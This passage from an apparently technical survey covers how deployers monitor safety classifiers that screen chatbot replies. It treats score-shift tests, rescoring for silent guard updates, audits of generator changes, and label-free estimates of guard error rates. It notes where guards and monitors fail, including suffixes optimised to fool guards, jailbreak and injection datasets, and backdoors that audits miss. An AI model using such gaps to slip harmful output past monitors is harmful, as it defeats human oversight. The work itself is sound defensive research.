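Misses have no comparable limit. Correct flags can't outnumber all flags, so the detection rate is at most the flag rate divided by the prevalence π, but this bound is below 100% only when π exceeds the flag rate. At a prevalence of 2% and a flag rate of 6.5%, the guard could be catching every harmful text or none, so it could miss anywhere from 0 to 200 per 10,000 texts.

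## Detecting a change in scores and setting alerts over time

A deployer who can't learn the guard's error rates can still detect a change in its scores. This is easier because it needs no labels and no assumption about label shift. It is also less useful, because an alert means only that something between the user's prompt and the guard's score has changed. The guard's errors may or may not have changed too.

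### Black box shift detection

Lipton and colleagues call the basic method black box shift detection. The deployer runs the guard on two samples of text and tests whether both sets of scores could come from the same distribution. If the guard hasn't changed, texts from the same distribution produce scores from the same distribution, so a real difference in scores means the texts differ too. But the texts can also change without changing the distribution of scores, for example when new harmful texts score like acceptable ones.

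The usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every score x, it compares the share F(x) of each sample that scores x or less, and it takes the largest gap:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

With n texts in one sample and m in the other, chance produces a gap D above 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) about 5% of the time. In the running example, 79% of the comments and 83.5% of the machine texts fall in the low bin, so D is 4.5 percentage points. With 5,000 comments, the threshold is 4.7 points for 1,000 machine texts and 3.6 points for 2,000. The deployer therefore needs somewhat more than 1,000 outputs to detect a fall in prevalence from 8% to 2%.

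Many guards return a separate score for each category of harm. If a deployer tests ten independent scores at the 5% level, at least one will produce a false alert about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so with ten scores the deployer acts only if the smallest p-value is below 0.5%. This works however strongly the scores depend on one another, but it makes real changes harder to detect.

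A change is easier to detect in scores than in texts because a score is a single number, while a text has thousands of features that could differ. Lipton and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits by removing half of the fives from one of the two sets being compared. A KS test on a classifier's outputs detected the removal more often than a leading test on the images did, and more training of the classifier made detection more reliable.

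### Comparing the texts themselves

Some changes leave the guard's scores alone. To find them, a deployer can compare embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents texts. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures whether texts resemble others in their own sample more than they resemble texts in the other sample. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) gives the estimate as

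MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ come from one sample and y and y′ from the other. The kernel k is a measure of similarity, typically one that falls from 1 towards 0 as two embeddings move apart.

*Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) points out that two finite samples from the same distribution can have a nonzero MMD. To see how large an MMD chance could produce, the deployer pools the texts, shuffles them into two new samples, recalculates MMD and repeats. According to *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022), 200 shuffles require 201 calculations. That paper proposes a variant that is hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* also reports that kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, which is a concern for embeddings with hundreds or thousands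 of dimensions.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell the samples apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Mark every text as old or new. This needs no judgement about harm.
2. Shuffle the texts and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict which sample a text came from.
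4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare the accuracy with 50%.

If nothing has changed, no classifier can beat a coin toss except by luck, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. With 1,000 test texts, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. When the classifier's true accuracy is 50% plus a margin ε, the chance of detecting the change is approximately

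Φ[(ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)],

where n is the number of test texts, z is 1.645 for the 5% level and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 55%, this gives 94% with 1,000 test texts and 41% with 200. Using more texts for training improves the classifier but leaves fewer for the test.

The classifier also helps to explain an alert, since the deployer can read the texts that it most confidently assigns to the new sample. If most of them are refusals or poems, the deployer can start by examining that kind of text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested the method on research papers, and it distinguished different subject areas in every trial across five comparisons, with 138 to 394 test items. Standard MMD did so in 88% to 100% of trials.

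### The results of *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. They altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and shifting them, removing part of a class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied each alteration's strength and the share of images affected, and gave each method between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set. The table shows how often each method detected a change at the 5% level, averaged over all the alterations.

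| What the method compares | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of a classifier trained for the original task | KS with Bonferroni | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Verdicts of the same classifier | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old and new images, with a classifier trained to separate them | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Images compressed by a network with random weights | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
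| Raw images | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |

Black box detection with full scores did best overall, even though most of the alterations were not label shift. Reducing the scores to verdicts made detection much worse, so a deployer should store the scores as well as the verdicts. The classifier trained to separate old from new images was weak with 100 images or fewer, because it uses half of them for training.

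The average detection rates don't show how hard it was to detect changes in the cases most like a guard's. Even the best method often missed the removal of images from one class, which changes only the class proportions. It detected this 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. When only a tenth of the images were altered, it detected the change 54% of the time with 1,000 images. Harmful replies usually make up far less than a tenth of a chatbot's output.

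A detected change is also weak evidence that the classifier has become less accurate. In one test, the old images showed 100 objects from one range of angles and the new images showed them from the opposite range. The method detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The method also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as interchangeable, because the sixes were slanted slightly differently. To check whether accuracy has fallen, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that look most typical of the new sample and testing the classifier on them. This still requires some labels, though far fewer than a full evaluation.

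### Choosing a baseline

If one sample contains human comments and the other a chatbot's replies, these tests will nearly always find a difference, if only in length or punctuation, so the deployer learns almost nothing from them. Even the 4.5-point gap between the guard's scores in the running example comes entirely from the fall in prevalence; its error rates are unchanged. A large enough sample will also trigger an alert if acceptable comments typically score 0.04 and acceptable replies 0.02, although both scores are far below the threshold and the guard flags neither.

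Once the guard is in use, earlier machine text is a better baseline than labelled comments for checking whether anything has changed since, for example, last month. Replies from the same chatbot to similar users share its length, grammar and tone, so a difference in scores is more likely to reflect a real change. Earlier replies also need no labels, so the baseline can be very large, which helps in detecting rare changes. If a change affects only 2% of texts, the gap it causes between the two curves in the KS test is at most 2 percentage points. With 5,000 labelled comments as the baseline, the deployer would need about 60,000 new texts to bring the test's threshold down to 2 points. With 100,000 earlier replies, fewer than 5,000 new texts would be enough.

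The drawback is that errors already in the baseline are treated as normal. Suppose the guard missed 230 harmful replies in every 10,000 in January and still misses 230 in June. Because the two months match, the deployer gets no alert in either. Only labels on the baseline would reveal those misses.

Updating the baseline creates a similar problem. A rolling baseline, such as the previous month's replies, avoids alerts about gradual, harmless changes in what users discuss. But if the guard's errors grow a little each month, the comparison can miss the increase because each month will look much like the last. Comparing new replies with both a rolling baseline and a frozen one reduces this risk but produces more false alerts.

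### Repeated tests and bets

When nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alert one time in twenty. A deployer who runs an independent test every day for 30 days then has a 79% chance of at least one false alert. Many monitors test much more often, using a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores, updated with every new text. Neighbouring windows share most of their texts, so the risk grows more slowly than with independent tests, but over a long enough period a false alert becomes almost certain.

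One remedy is to set the threshold by simulation. The deployer assembles many streams of text in which nothing changes, records the largest KS gap in each, and picks a threshold that only a few per cent of these gaps exceed. This controls false alerts for streams of that length and composition, but not necessarily for longer ones.

Anytime-valid tests give a stronger guarantee. They control the false positive rate across all sample sizes at once, so a deployer can check after every text and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough (*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, 2026). Many current versions use an imaginary bettor. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, apply the idea to comparing two streams. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the streams differ. If the streams don't differ,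 each bet must be fair, meaning that the expected wealth after it equals the wealth before. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 5%, the deployer raises an alert when the wealth reaches 20.

A simple version pairs each new reply with one from the baseline. The wealth rises by 20% if the guard flags only the new reply, falls by 20% if it flags only the baseline reply, and otherwise stays the same. While the flag rate stays at 6.5%, gains and losses are equally likely. If the flag rate on new replies doubles to 13%, gains become about twice as common as losses, and the wealth grows by about 1% per pair, typically reaching 20 after around 310 pairs. A larger change would trigger the alert sooner. The deployer doesn't have to choose a sample size in advance.

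This version takes longer to detect a change after a long period without one. Losing 20% after gaining 20% leaves the bettor with 96% of the starting sum, so after 1,000 pairs with no change, the typical wealth is about 0.08. Detecting a doubling of the flag rate would then take around 570 pairs. Shekhar and Ramdas reduce these losses by adapting the bets to past results. The bets stay fair as long as each one is fixed before the next pair arrives. They can also use the full scores or embeddings instead of flags, and one version is based on MMD.

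The guarantee covers only false alerts, meaning alerts raised when the two streams have the same distribution. If users start asking for more crime fiction and the guard's scores rise, an alert is statistically correct even if the guard makes no more mistakes than before.

### A trial on four guards

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a sliding-window KS monitor on four guards: two small classifiers (a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Text-Moderation) and two language models (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma). Each run fed a guard 500 harmless prompts, then 300 prompts of one of five other kinds: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long harmless conversations, real jailbreak prompts, and harmful prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a guard. With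 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores, this made 800 runs.

The monitor compared each window with the first 100 or 200 scores of the stream. Leong set the threshold by simulation on 50 streams without a change. A run counted as a success if the monitor gave an alert after the change began and none on a parallel stream without a change. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It eventually gave an alert in every run, so all 106 failures were due to false alerts, either before the change or on the parallel stream.

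With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from about 24 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreak prompts to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish. The false alert rate on the parallel streams was between 2.0% and 9.5%, depending on the guard, but each stream contained only 500 prompts. Even at the lowest rate, a chatbot handling 100,000 prompts a day, the equivalent of 200 such streams, could produce about four false alerts daily.

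Leong cautions that the benchmark tests whether a monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not whether the guard has become less accurate. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the changed ones harmful, so a guard that recognised every harmful prompt would have produced the clearest change. In the long conversations, the test software cut every text after 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage completely in 200 of the 300 cases. The monitor still gave alerts, with average delays of 25 to 47 prompts, in response to text that was mostly harmless. All the inputs were prompts, so the delays may differ for a chatbot's replies.

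Leong tested whether varied traffic would cause more false alerts by collecting 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code, fiction requests and conversations of several turns, and scoring them with DeBERTa. The false alert rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing contributed most. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 62% of the creative prompts, and although Leong removed these beforehand, the scores of the rest still had a distinctive pattern. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A deployer should calibrate a monitor on real traffic and recalibrate it when a new group of users arrives.

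Rare changes were also hard to detect. In a simulation, a KS test with a window of 100 detected the change at least 80% of the time only when changed texts made up at least 20% of the stream. CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control that adds up small deviations until their total crosses a threshold, reached the same detection rate when only 4% of texts had changed, but it took about 930 texts to detect the change. Its reliability on mixed traffic is unclear, because it gave false alerts on practically every stream in one run and on only 6.6% of streams in another.

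Leong also compared KS with a betting test, using the same 500 reference scores for both. The mean delay was 27.5 prompts for KS and 35.7 for the betting test. The bets were also fair only if the deployer knew the true average reference score. In simulations, estimating it from 500 scores raised the false alert rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%. The betting test's guarantee therefore comes with a longer delay and depends on a large baseline. MMD on the guards' embeddings detected every change in the first full window, but it also gave false alerts on 10% of unchanged windows for Llama Guard. Because it detected every kind of change equally fast, it would be hard to use as a measure of how serious a change is.

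### Text, generator or guard

An alert on live traffic can have three causes. Users may be asking about different things, the language model may be answering differently, or the guard may be scoring the same text differently. These call for different responses, and a deployer can tell them apart by keeping some parts of the process fixed.

| What the deployer scores | What stays fixed | Possible sources of a change in scores |
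|---|---|---|
| Live replies | Nothing | Users' prompts, the generating model or the guard |
| Fresh replies to stored prompts | The prompts and the guard | The generating model |
| Stored texts | The texts | The guard |

Changes in the guard are easy to overlook because most research on shift assumes the guard stays the same. Perspective's unannounced retraining is the best-documented case. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* compares the scores Gehman and colleagues published in 2020 with scores for the same texts from February 2023. The rescoring moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic, nearly halving the number above 0.5. Gehman and colleagues had selected 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the score range, but after rescoring only 5,228 remained in the top quarter, while the bottom quarter had grown to 48,600.

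Many of the new scores were better. The score for a sentence introducing an Indonesian football club, Semen Padang, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an internet-connected product dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for some sentences with obscene compound words rose from around 0.1 to above 0.7. But anyone comparing a chatbot's 2020 and 2023 scores would have credited the chatbot with an improvement that came partly or wholly from changes to Perspective.

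The retraining also changed comparisons between language models. HELM had scored 37 models at different times over about six months and did not update its published scores when Perspective changed. Rescoring the same generations in April 2023 changed the share of toxic output for 13 models and the ranking of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd because its measured toxicity fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the largest differences.

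### Rescoring a fixed set of texts

As a remedy, they propose that a benchmark's maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the results have changed, the maintainers should also rescore all the earlier models, and mark or remove any they can't rescore. A deployer can rescore a control set on a schedule, such as every night, and before any comparison with older results.

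This check is much more sensitive than a test on live traffic. It compares each text's score with the same text's earlier score, so a single difference shows that the guard has changed, provided the guard normally gives the same text the same score. If scores vary slightly from run to run, as they do with some guards based on language models, the deployer should first score the set several times to measure the normal variation. The set should include texts just above and below the threshold, where a small change in score flips the verdict. It should also include machine-written text of the kind the guard now handles, since an update could change scores on long replies but not on short comments.

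If the set includes the labelled reference text, the deployer can use the old labels to calculate the updated guard's false alarm and miss rates on that text. The deployer can then tell whether the update made the guard better or worse on comments, but not whether it had the same effect on machine text.

Perspective's closure won't end the problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its moderation service under a name that always points to the latest model, so the model behind it may change. A guard with downloadable weights stays the same until the deployer replaces it. But guards such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also take a written policy as input, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track versions of these policies no better than they tracked versions of models. Rewording a policy can change the scores, just as retraining can, and rescoring the fixed set will reveal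 both kinds of change.

### Testing the generator on fixed prompts

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a betting test for changes in the generator. They send each prompt to an earlier version of a language model and to the current one, and score both replies with the same guard. The prompts and the guard are the same on both sides, so a systematic difference in scores must come from the models. After each pair of replies, with scores b and b′,

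new wealth = old wealth × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε.

φ is a small neural network, trained only on earlier pairs, that learns which scores have become more or less common. The tolerance ε makes every bet slightly unfavourable, so the wealth grows only if the difference between the models exceeds what the deployer will accept. With ε = 0, the test checks for any difference.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models, saving ten versions of each along the way, and used Perspective to score replies to prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false alert rate stayed below 5%.

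They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks to see whether harmless-looking updates affect toxicity. They set the tolerance to the difference that arises when the same model runs with other sampling settings, such as more randomness in its choice of words. The test detected all five versions. The most toxic one, tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, scored higher than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. A deployer who tested only updates that seemed relevant to safety would have missed this one.

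Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only after a rare trigger that the stored prompts may not contain. The test also can't detect harmful replies that the guard scores like acceptable ones.

Correctly attributing a change in the flag rate to the generator can still mislead about how much harm has changed. By the error counts in *HATEBENCH*, Perspective flagged about 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts and 67% of the GPT-4 texts, which answered the same prompts. The share of hateful texts more than halved between the two models, but extra false alarms hid most of the fall. A test on the flags from all of these texts would have detected the difference and correctly attributed it to the change of model, but the difference would have looked like a slight fall in toxicity.

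## Estimating error rates from confidence, agreement and learned correctness

A deployer mainly wants to know how many harmful texts the guard is passing and how many acceptable ones it is flagging, which an alert about changed scores doesn't show. Other methods are designed to estimate these errors directly, replacing labels with the guard's own confidence, the verdicts of other models, or the predictions of a model trained on the guard's past mistakes. Unlabelled text alone doesn't determine a guard's accuracy, so each method needs an assumption about how machine text relates to reference text, and the quality of its estimate depends on how well that assumption holds.

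### Averaging calibrated scores

Suppose a guard's scores are calibrated on the machine text. A passed text with a score of 0.08 then has an 8% chance of being a miss, and a flagged text with a score of 0.58 has a 42% chance of being a false alarm. Adding up these chances gives both error rates:

detection rate = (sum of scores over flagged texts) / (sum of scores over all texts),

false alarm rate = (sum of 1 − score over flagged texts) / (sum of 1 − score over all texts).

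In the running example, 8,350 of the 10,000 machine texts fall in the low bin, 1,000 in the middle bin and 650 in the high bin. If the scores are right, about 85, 80 and 378 of these are harmful. The guard flags only the texts in the high bin, so it catches 378 of the 543 harmful texts, a detection rate of 70%. The other 272 texts it flags are false alarms, which is 2.9% of the 9,457 acceptable texts.

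This method assumes a stable calibration curve. Under label shift, the same texts imply a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, as on the reference text. If only prevalence had fallen, averaging the scores would therefore wrongly indicate that both rates had changed. A deployer who is confident of label shift can correct the scores for the new prevalence before averaging them, but this gives 80% and 5% only because the correction assumes those rates.

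The Perspective results in *HATEBENCH* show how far off the estimate can be when neither assumption holds. A deployer who assumed that Perspective's flags and passes were right as often on GPT-4 text as on GPT-3.5 text would estimate an accuracy of 90% and a false alarm rate of 15%, but the real figures were 62% and 54%.

Researchers more often average the guard's confidence in its own verdict, which estimates accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. In the running example, this gives 95.6%. An overconfident guard makes the estimate too high. If the guard gave its high bin a score of 0.9 instead of 0.58, the average would be 97.7%. A variant called difference of confidences starts from the accuracy that the developers measured:

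estimated accuracy = reference accuracy + (average confidence on machine text − average confidence on reference text).

For the overconfident guard, this gives 93.8 + (97.7 − 97.3) = 94.2%. If the relation between scores and harm were stable, the true accuracy would be 95.6%, so the variant reduces the estimation error from 2.1 points to 1.4. It would remove the error only if the guard were equally overconfident on both bodies of text.

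### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a different use of confidence, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't need the scores to be probabilities:

1. Measure the guard's error rate on the reference text. In the running example it is 6.2%.
2. Find the confidence level t that 6.2% of the reference texts fall below.
3. Take the share of machine texts below t as the estimated error rate.

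The guard will judge some texts below t correctly and some above t incorrectly. ATC still gives the correct error rate if these two groups are the same size on the machine text, as they are by construction on the reference text.

In the running example, the guard is least confident in its high bin, which holds 11% of the reference texts, so t must lie inside that bin, with 56% of the bin's texts below t. The bin holds 6.5% of the machine texts, and if they split in the same way, ATC estimates an error rate of 56% of 6.5%, or 3.7%. The true rate is 5.3% under label shift and 4.4% under a stable calibration curve, so the estimate is too low in both cases. It shrinks in proportion to the high bin, but about a quarter of the guard's mistakes on the reference texts are misses in the other two bins.

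Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple model where a classifier relies on one reliable feature and one misleading one. For a guard, the misleading feature might be swearing. ATC correctly tracks the guard's accuracy if the only change is how often swearing misleads it. The proof fails if the reliable feature becomes weaker, and in a simulation of this case ATC overestimated accuracy. A shift in harmful text from open abuse to polite hostility could be a change of this kind.

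Their 2022 benchmark compared ATC with the older methods on images and text. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on reference labels. The disagreement column covers a method that compares two separately trained models.

| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, grouped by identities mentioned | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
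| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Images of living things, new subtypes in each class | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

ATC had the smallest error in all four tests, but its error on CivilComments was still 7.1 points, even though the training and test data were both human comments from the same collection. All the methods did far worse when the test images showed subtypes absent from the training data, such as a new kind of animal within a familiar class. Moving from comments to chatbot replies is arguably closer to introducing new subtypes than to changing reviewers. The models in the benchmark are old (the text classifiers were versions of DistilBERT), so the figures are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

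### Disagreement between two training runs

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks on the same data with different random seeds. They found that the share of new inputs on which the two networks disagreed was close to the error rate of either one. This is surprising because two models that are each wrong on 10% of texts could disagree on anywhere from 0% of them, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if their mistakes never overlap.

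The explanation is calibration, this time of the whole collection of possible training runs. Take a group of texts that 10% of runs flag and 90% pass. Two random runs disagree on such a text with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If the collection is calibrated, 10% of these texts are really harmful, and a random run is wrong with probability

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

If 30% of the texts are harmful instead, a run's error rate rises to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. The first product covers harmful texts that the run passes, and the second covers acceptable texts that it flags. The runs still disagree on only 18% of the texts. If every run passes the same harmful text, the runs don't disagree on it.

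In the image experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate when both networks were trained on the same data. They also trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on another, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. With pretrained networks, the disagreement rate stayed close to the error rate for all but three combinations of styles. In two of those three, the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches.

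Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate matters most. Checking the calibration on new data also requires labels. The benchmark by Garg and colleagues supports Kirsch and Gal's concern in the case of text, since estimates based on disagreement had the largest error of the four methods on both text collections.

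Few deployers could use this method, because it requires training the guard a second time. Comparing two existing guards is easier, but the theory doesn't cover it, and guards trained on similar comments may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would make them look more accurate than they are.

### Agreement across many models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement in a way that doesn't require it to equal accuracy. Their starting point is an earlier finding that, for many changes in the data, the accuracies of different models on old and new data lie close to a straight line after rescaling. They found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often lies on nearly the same line, and agreement needs no labels. For guards, the procedure would be:

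1. Collect at least three neural-network guards and measure the accuracy of each on the reference text.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two agree on the reference text and how often on the machine text.
3. Convert these shares with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
4. Put each guard's reference accuracy into the same line:

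Φ⁻¹(accuracy on machine text) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on reference text) + b.

If the fitted line had a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2, a guard with 93.8% accuracy on the reference text would have an estimated accuracy of 85% on the machine text. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data.

Unlike the confidence methods, this one gives a sign of when its estimates may be unreliable. In tests by Baek and colleagues, whenever agreement did not lie on a clear line, accuracy did not either. On six image collections with a clear line, the line explained at least 97% of the variation in agreement. On two others, one of cancer tissue and one of wild animals photographed by camera traps, it explained only 23% and 42%. ALine-D's average error was about 5 points on those two and between 0.3 and 4 points on the collections with a clear line. ATC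 was off by about 12 points on both of the difficult collections.

A clear line doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of a standard image set, the line explained over 99% of the variation in agreement, but its slope was 0.84, while the slope for accuracy was 0.77. ALine-D's error there was 3.9 points, its largest on any collection with a clear line. A deployer couldn't have seen the difference in slopes, because calculating the accuracy slope requires labels.

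Baek and colleagues had at least 150 models for most of their tests, far more than a deployer could reasonably run. As a substitute that takes less computing, they suggest saving copies of a single model at different stages of its training. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points in one test and 3.6 in another. Deployers can use this method only if they train their own guard. Nearly all of the evidence comes from images.

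### Accuracy when harm is rare

ATC and the agreement methods estimate accuracy, which is a poor measure of a guard when few texts are harmful. If 2% of texts are harmful, a guard that flags nothing is 98% accurate. Under label shift, the guard in the running example catches 80% of harmful texts but is only 94.7% accurate because of its false alarms.

If this guard's detection rate fell from 80% to zero and its false alarms didn't change, its accuracy would drop by only 1.6 points. ATC's average error is the same size on Amazon reviews, its best result in the table, and more than four times as large on CivilComments. An accuracy estimate with errors this large can't show whether the guard catches most harmful texts or none.

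Agreement has the same weakness. Most texts are acceptable and most guards pass them, so two guards will agree on nearly everything even if neither detects any harm.

Estimating errors separately for passed and flagged texts, as with the averaged scores at the start of this section, gives the deployer the right quantities but doesn't make them easier to estimate. Passed texts far outnumber flagged ones, so the estimated number of misses depends on very small probabilities. In the running example, raising the low bin's harmful share from 1% to 2% would add about 83 misses per 10,000 texts and lower the estimated detection rate from 70% to 60%. Few reference samples are large enough to estimate such a small share precisely, and the share may be different in machine text.

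### High confidence in a failed classifier

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (March 2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report an extreme case of confidence failing to follow accuracy. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on 7,000 comments from CivilComments, half of them toxic, and tested it on another 2,000. Its inputs were embeddings that a Qwen language model had computed from the comments. Sahoo and colleagues then perturbed the test embeddings to imitate what might happen if a company updated the language model but kept the old classifier.

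Under the disturbance, accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the same as guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A deployer who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would have overestimated it by 21 points. Difference of confidences would have done no better, because the classifier had been almost perfectly calibrated beforehand. The classifier's confidence was above 0.8 on 72% of its mistakes. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates, and its confidence rises with the sum's distance from zero. Random noise often moves the sum to the wrong side of zero without bringing it any closer to zero, so the classifier is often wrong with high confidence.

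This experiment perturbed the embeddings, not the text, so it provides no evidence about how guards behave on machine-written text. The perturbation was also much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise level at which the classifier failed as a rotation of about 1 degree. That level was random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, which by their own formula rotates an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far real model updates move embeddings.

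The failure would also have been easier to notice than they fear. An ordinary shift monitor could detect a 12-point fall in average confidence, and rescoring a fixed set of texts would have revealed the problem immediately. It would be a mistake, though, to read the new average confidence of 0.73 as an accuracy of 73%.

### Predicting whether a verdict is right

If a guard's own confidence is unreliable, a separate model might learn to recognise the guard's mistakes. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman developed such correctness models at Microsoft in *CorrectGuard* (October 2026), for services where privacy rules forbid people from reading users' texts. A correctness model receives a text and the guard's verdict, and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. It is trained on labelled public datasets and has no access to the guard's internals.

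Faulkner and colleagues used a leave-one-dataset-out design to imitate unfamiliar traffic. Their 13 datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents, attempts to extract secret information, and harmless prompts. In each round they built the correctness model from 12 datasets and tested it on the one left out. The results are averages over the 13 rounds.

They compared three main kinds of correctness model. The first was GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten labelled examples. The second was a fine-tuned language model with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Phi-4 did best among these. The third, which needed the least compute, was a small neural network that read an embedding of the text. The table shows how often each model was right about whether the guard's verdict was correct. A model that called every verdict correct would be right as often as the guard itself,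 so only accuracy above the guard's counts as a gain.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | GPT-5.4, best version | Phi-4 | Network on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% |

The gains from GPT-5.4 are large because it was in effect acting as a second, better guard. With only two possible verdicts, deciding that one is wrong is the same as choosing the other. GPT-5.4 had the most mistakes to find in the weakest guard's verdicts, but there was plenty of room to improve on all three guards, which missed 46% to 59% of the harmful items in these datasets.

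The gains also varied between datasets. For Granite Guardian, the two most consistent versions of GPT-5.4 improved on the guard's accuracy in 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was OpenOrca, which contains only harmless prompts. This is a concern for deployers because ordinary chatbot traffic is also mostly harmless. If the guard is already right about nearly all of it, a correctness model can add more mistakes than it finds.

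Calibration on the unseen datasets was poor. The correctness models' ECE ranged from a best of 0.206, for Phi-4 judging GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts, to a worst of 0.354. GPT-5.4 has no calibration figures because it returned verdicts without probabilities. A deployer would estimate the guard's accuracy by averaging the predicted probabilities. The error of that average can't exceed the ECE, but it can equal it if the model is overconfident throughout. Even the best pairing could therefore be off by about 20 percentage points on a typical new dataset.

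The models were better at ranking verdicts than at assigning them probabilities. Using the best ranking for each guard, Faulkner and colleagues could select 24% to 36% of its verdicts with an error rate of at most 10% among those selected. They recommend using the scores to decide which verdicts to accept and which to review, but advise against using them to estimate a guard's overall accuracy. A deployer with a small labelling budget could use the ranking to find mistakes faster, but the resulting sample wouldn't be representative.

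### A separate probe for each verdict

Sandoval and Topcu (August 2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, look for signs of error inside the guard. A guard based on a language model represents each text as thousands of numbers before it gives a verdict. These numbers may contain information that the verdict doesn't reflect, because the underlying language model learned about much more than moderation. Sandoval and Topcu use a probe, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input, to estimate the probability that the guard's verdict conflicts with the deployer's policy.

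Their method trains one probe on texts that the guard passed and another on texts that it flagged. The signs of error may differ between the two groups, because a wrong "safe" verdict means the text is harmful, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict means it is acceptable. GPT-5-Nano, a smaller language model, labelled the training texts by applying a written policy, and it agreed well with human annotators. In all 60 paired comparisons, across three guards and two datasets, using two probes gave better agreement with the policy than using one.

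If the probes are calibrated on current traffic, their averages give the deployer both kinds of error. Let F be the flag rate, u the average estimated probability of error among passed texts, and v the same average among flagged texts. Then

miss rate = (1 − F)u / [(1 − F)u + F(1 − v)].

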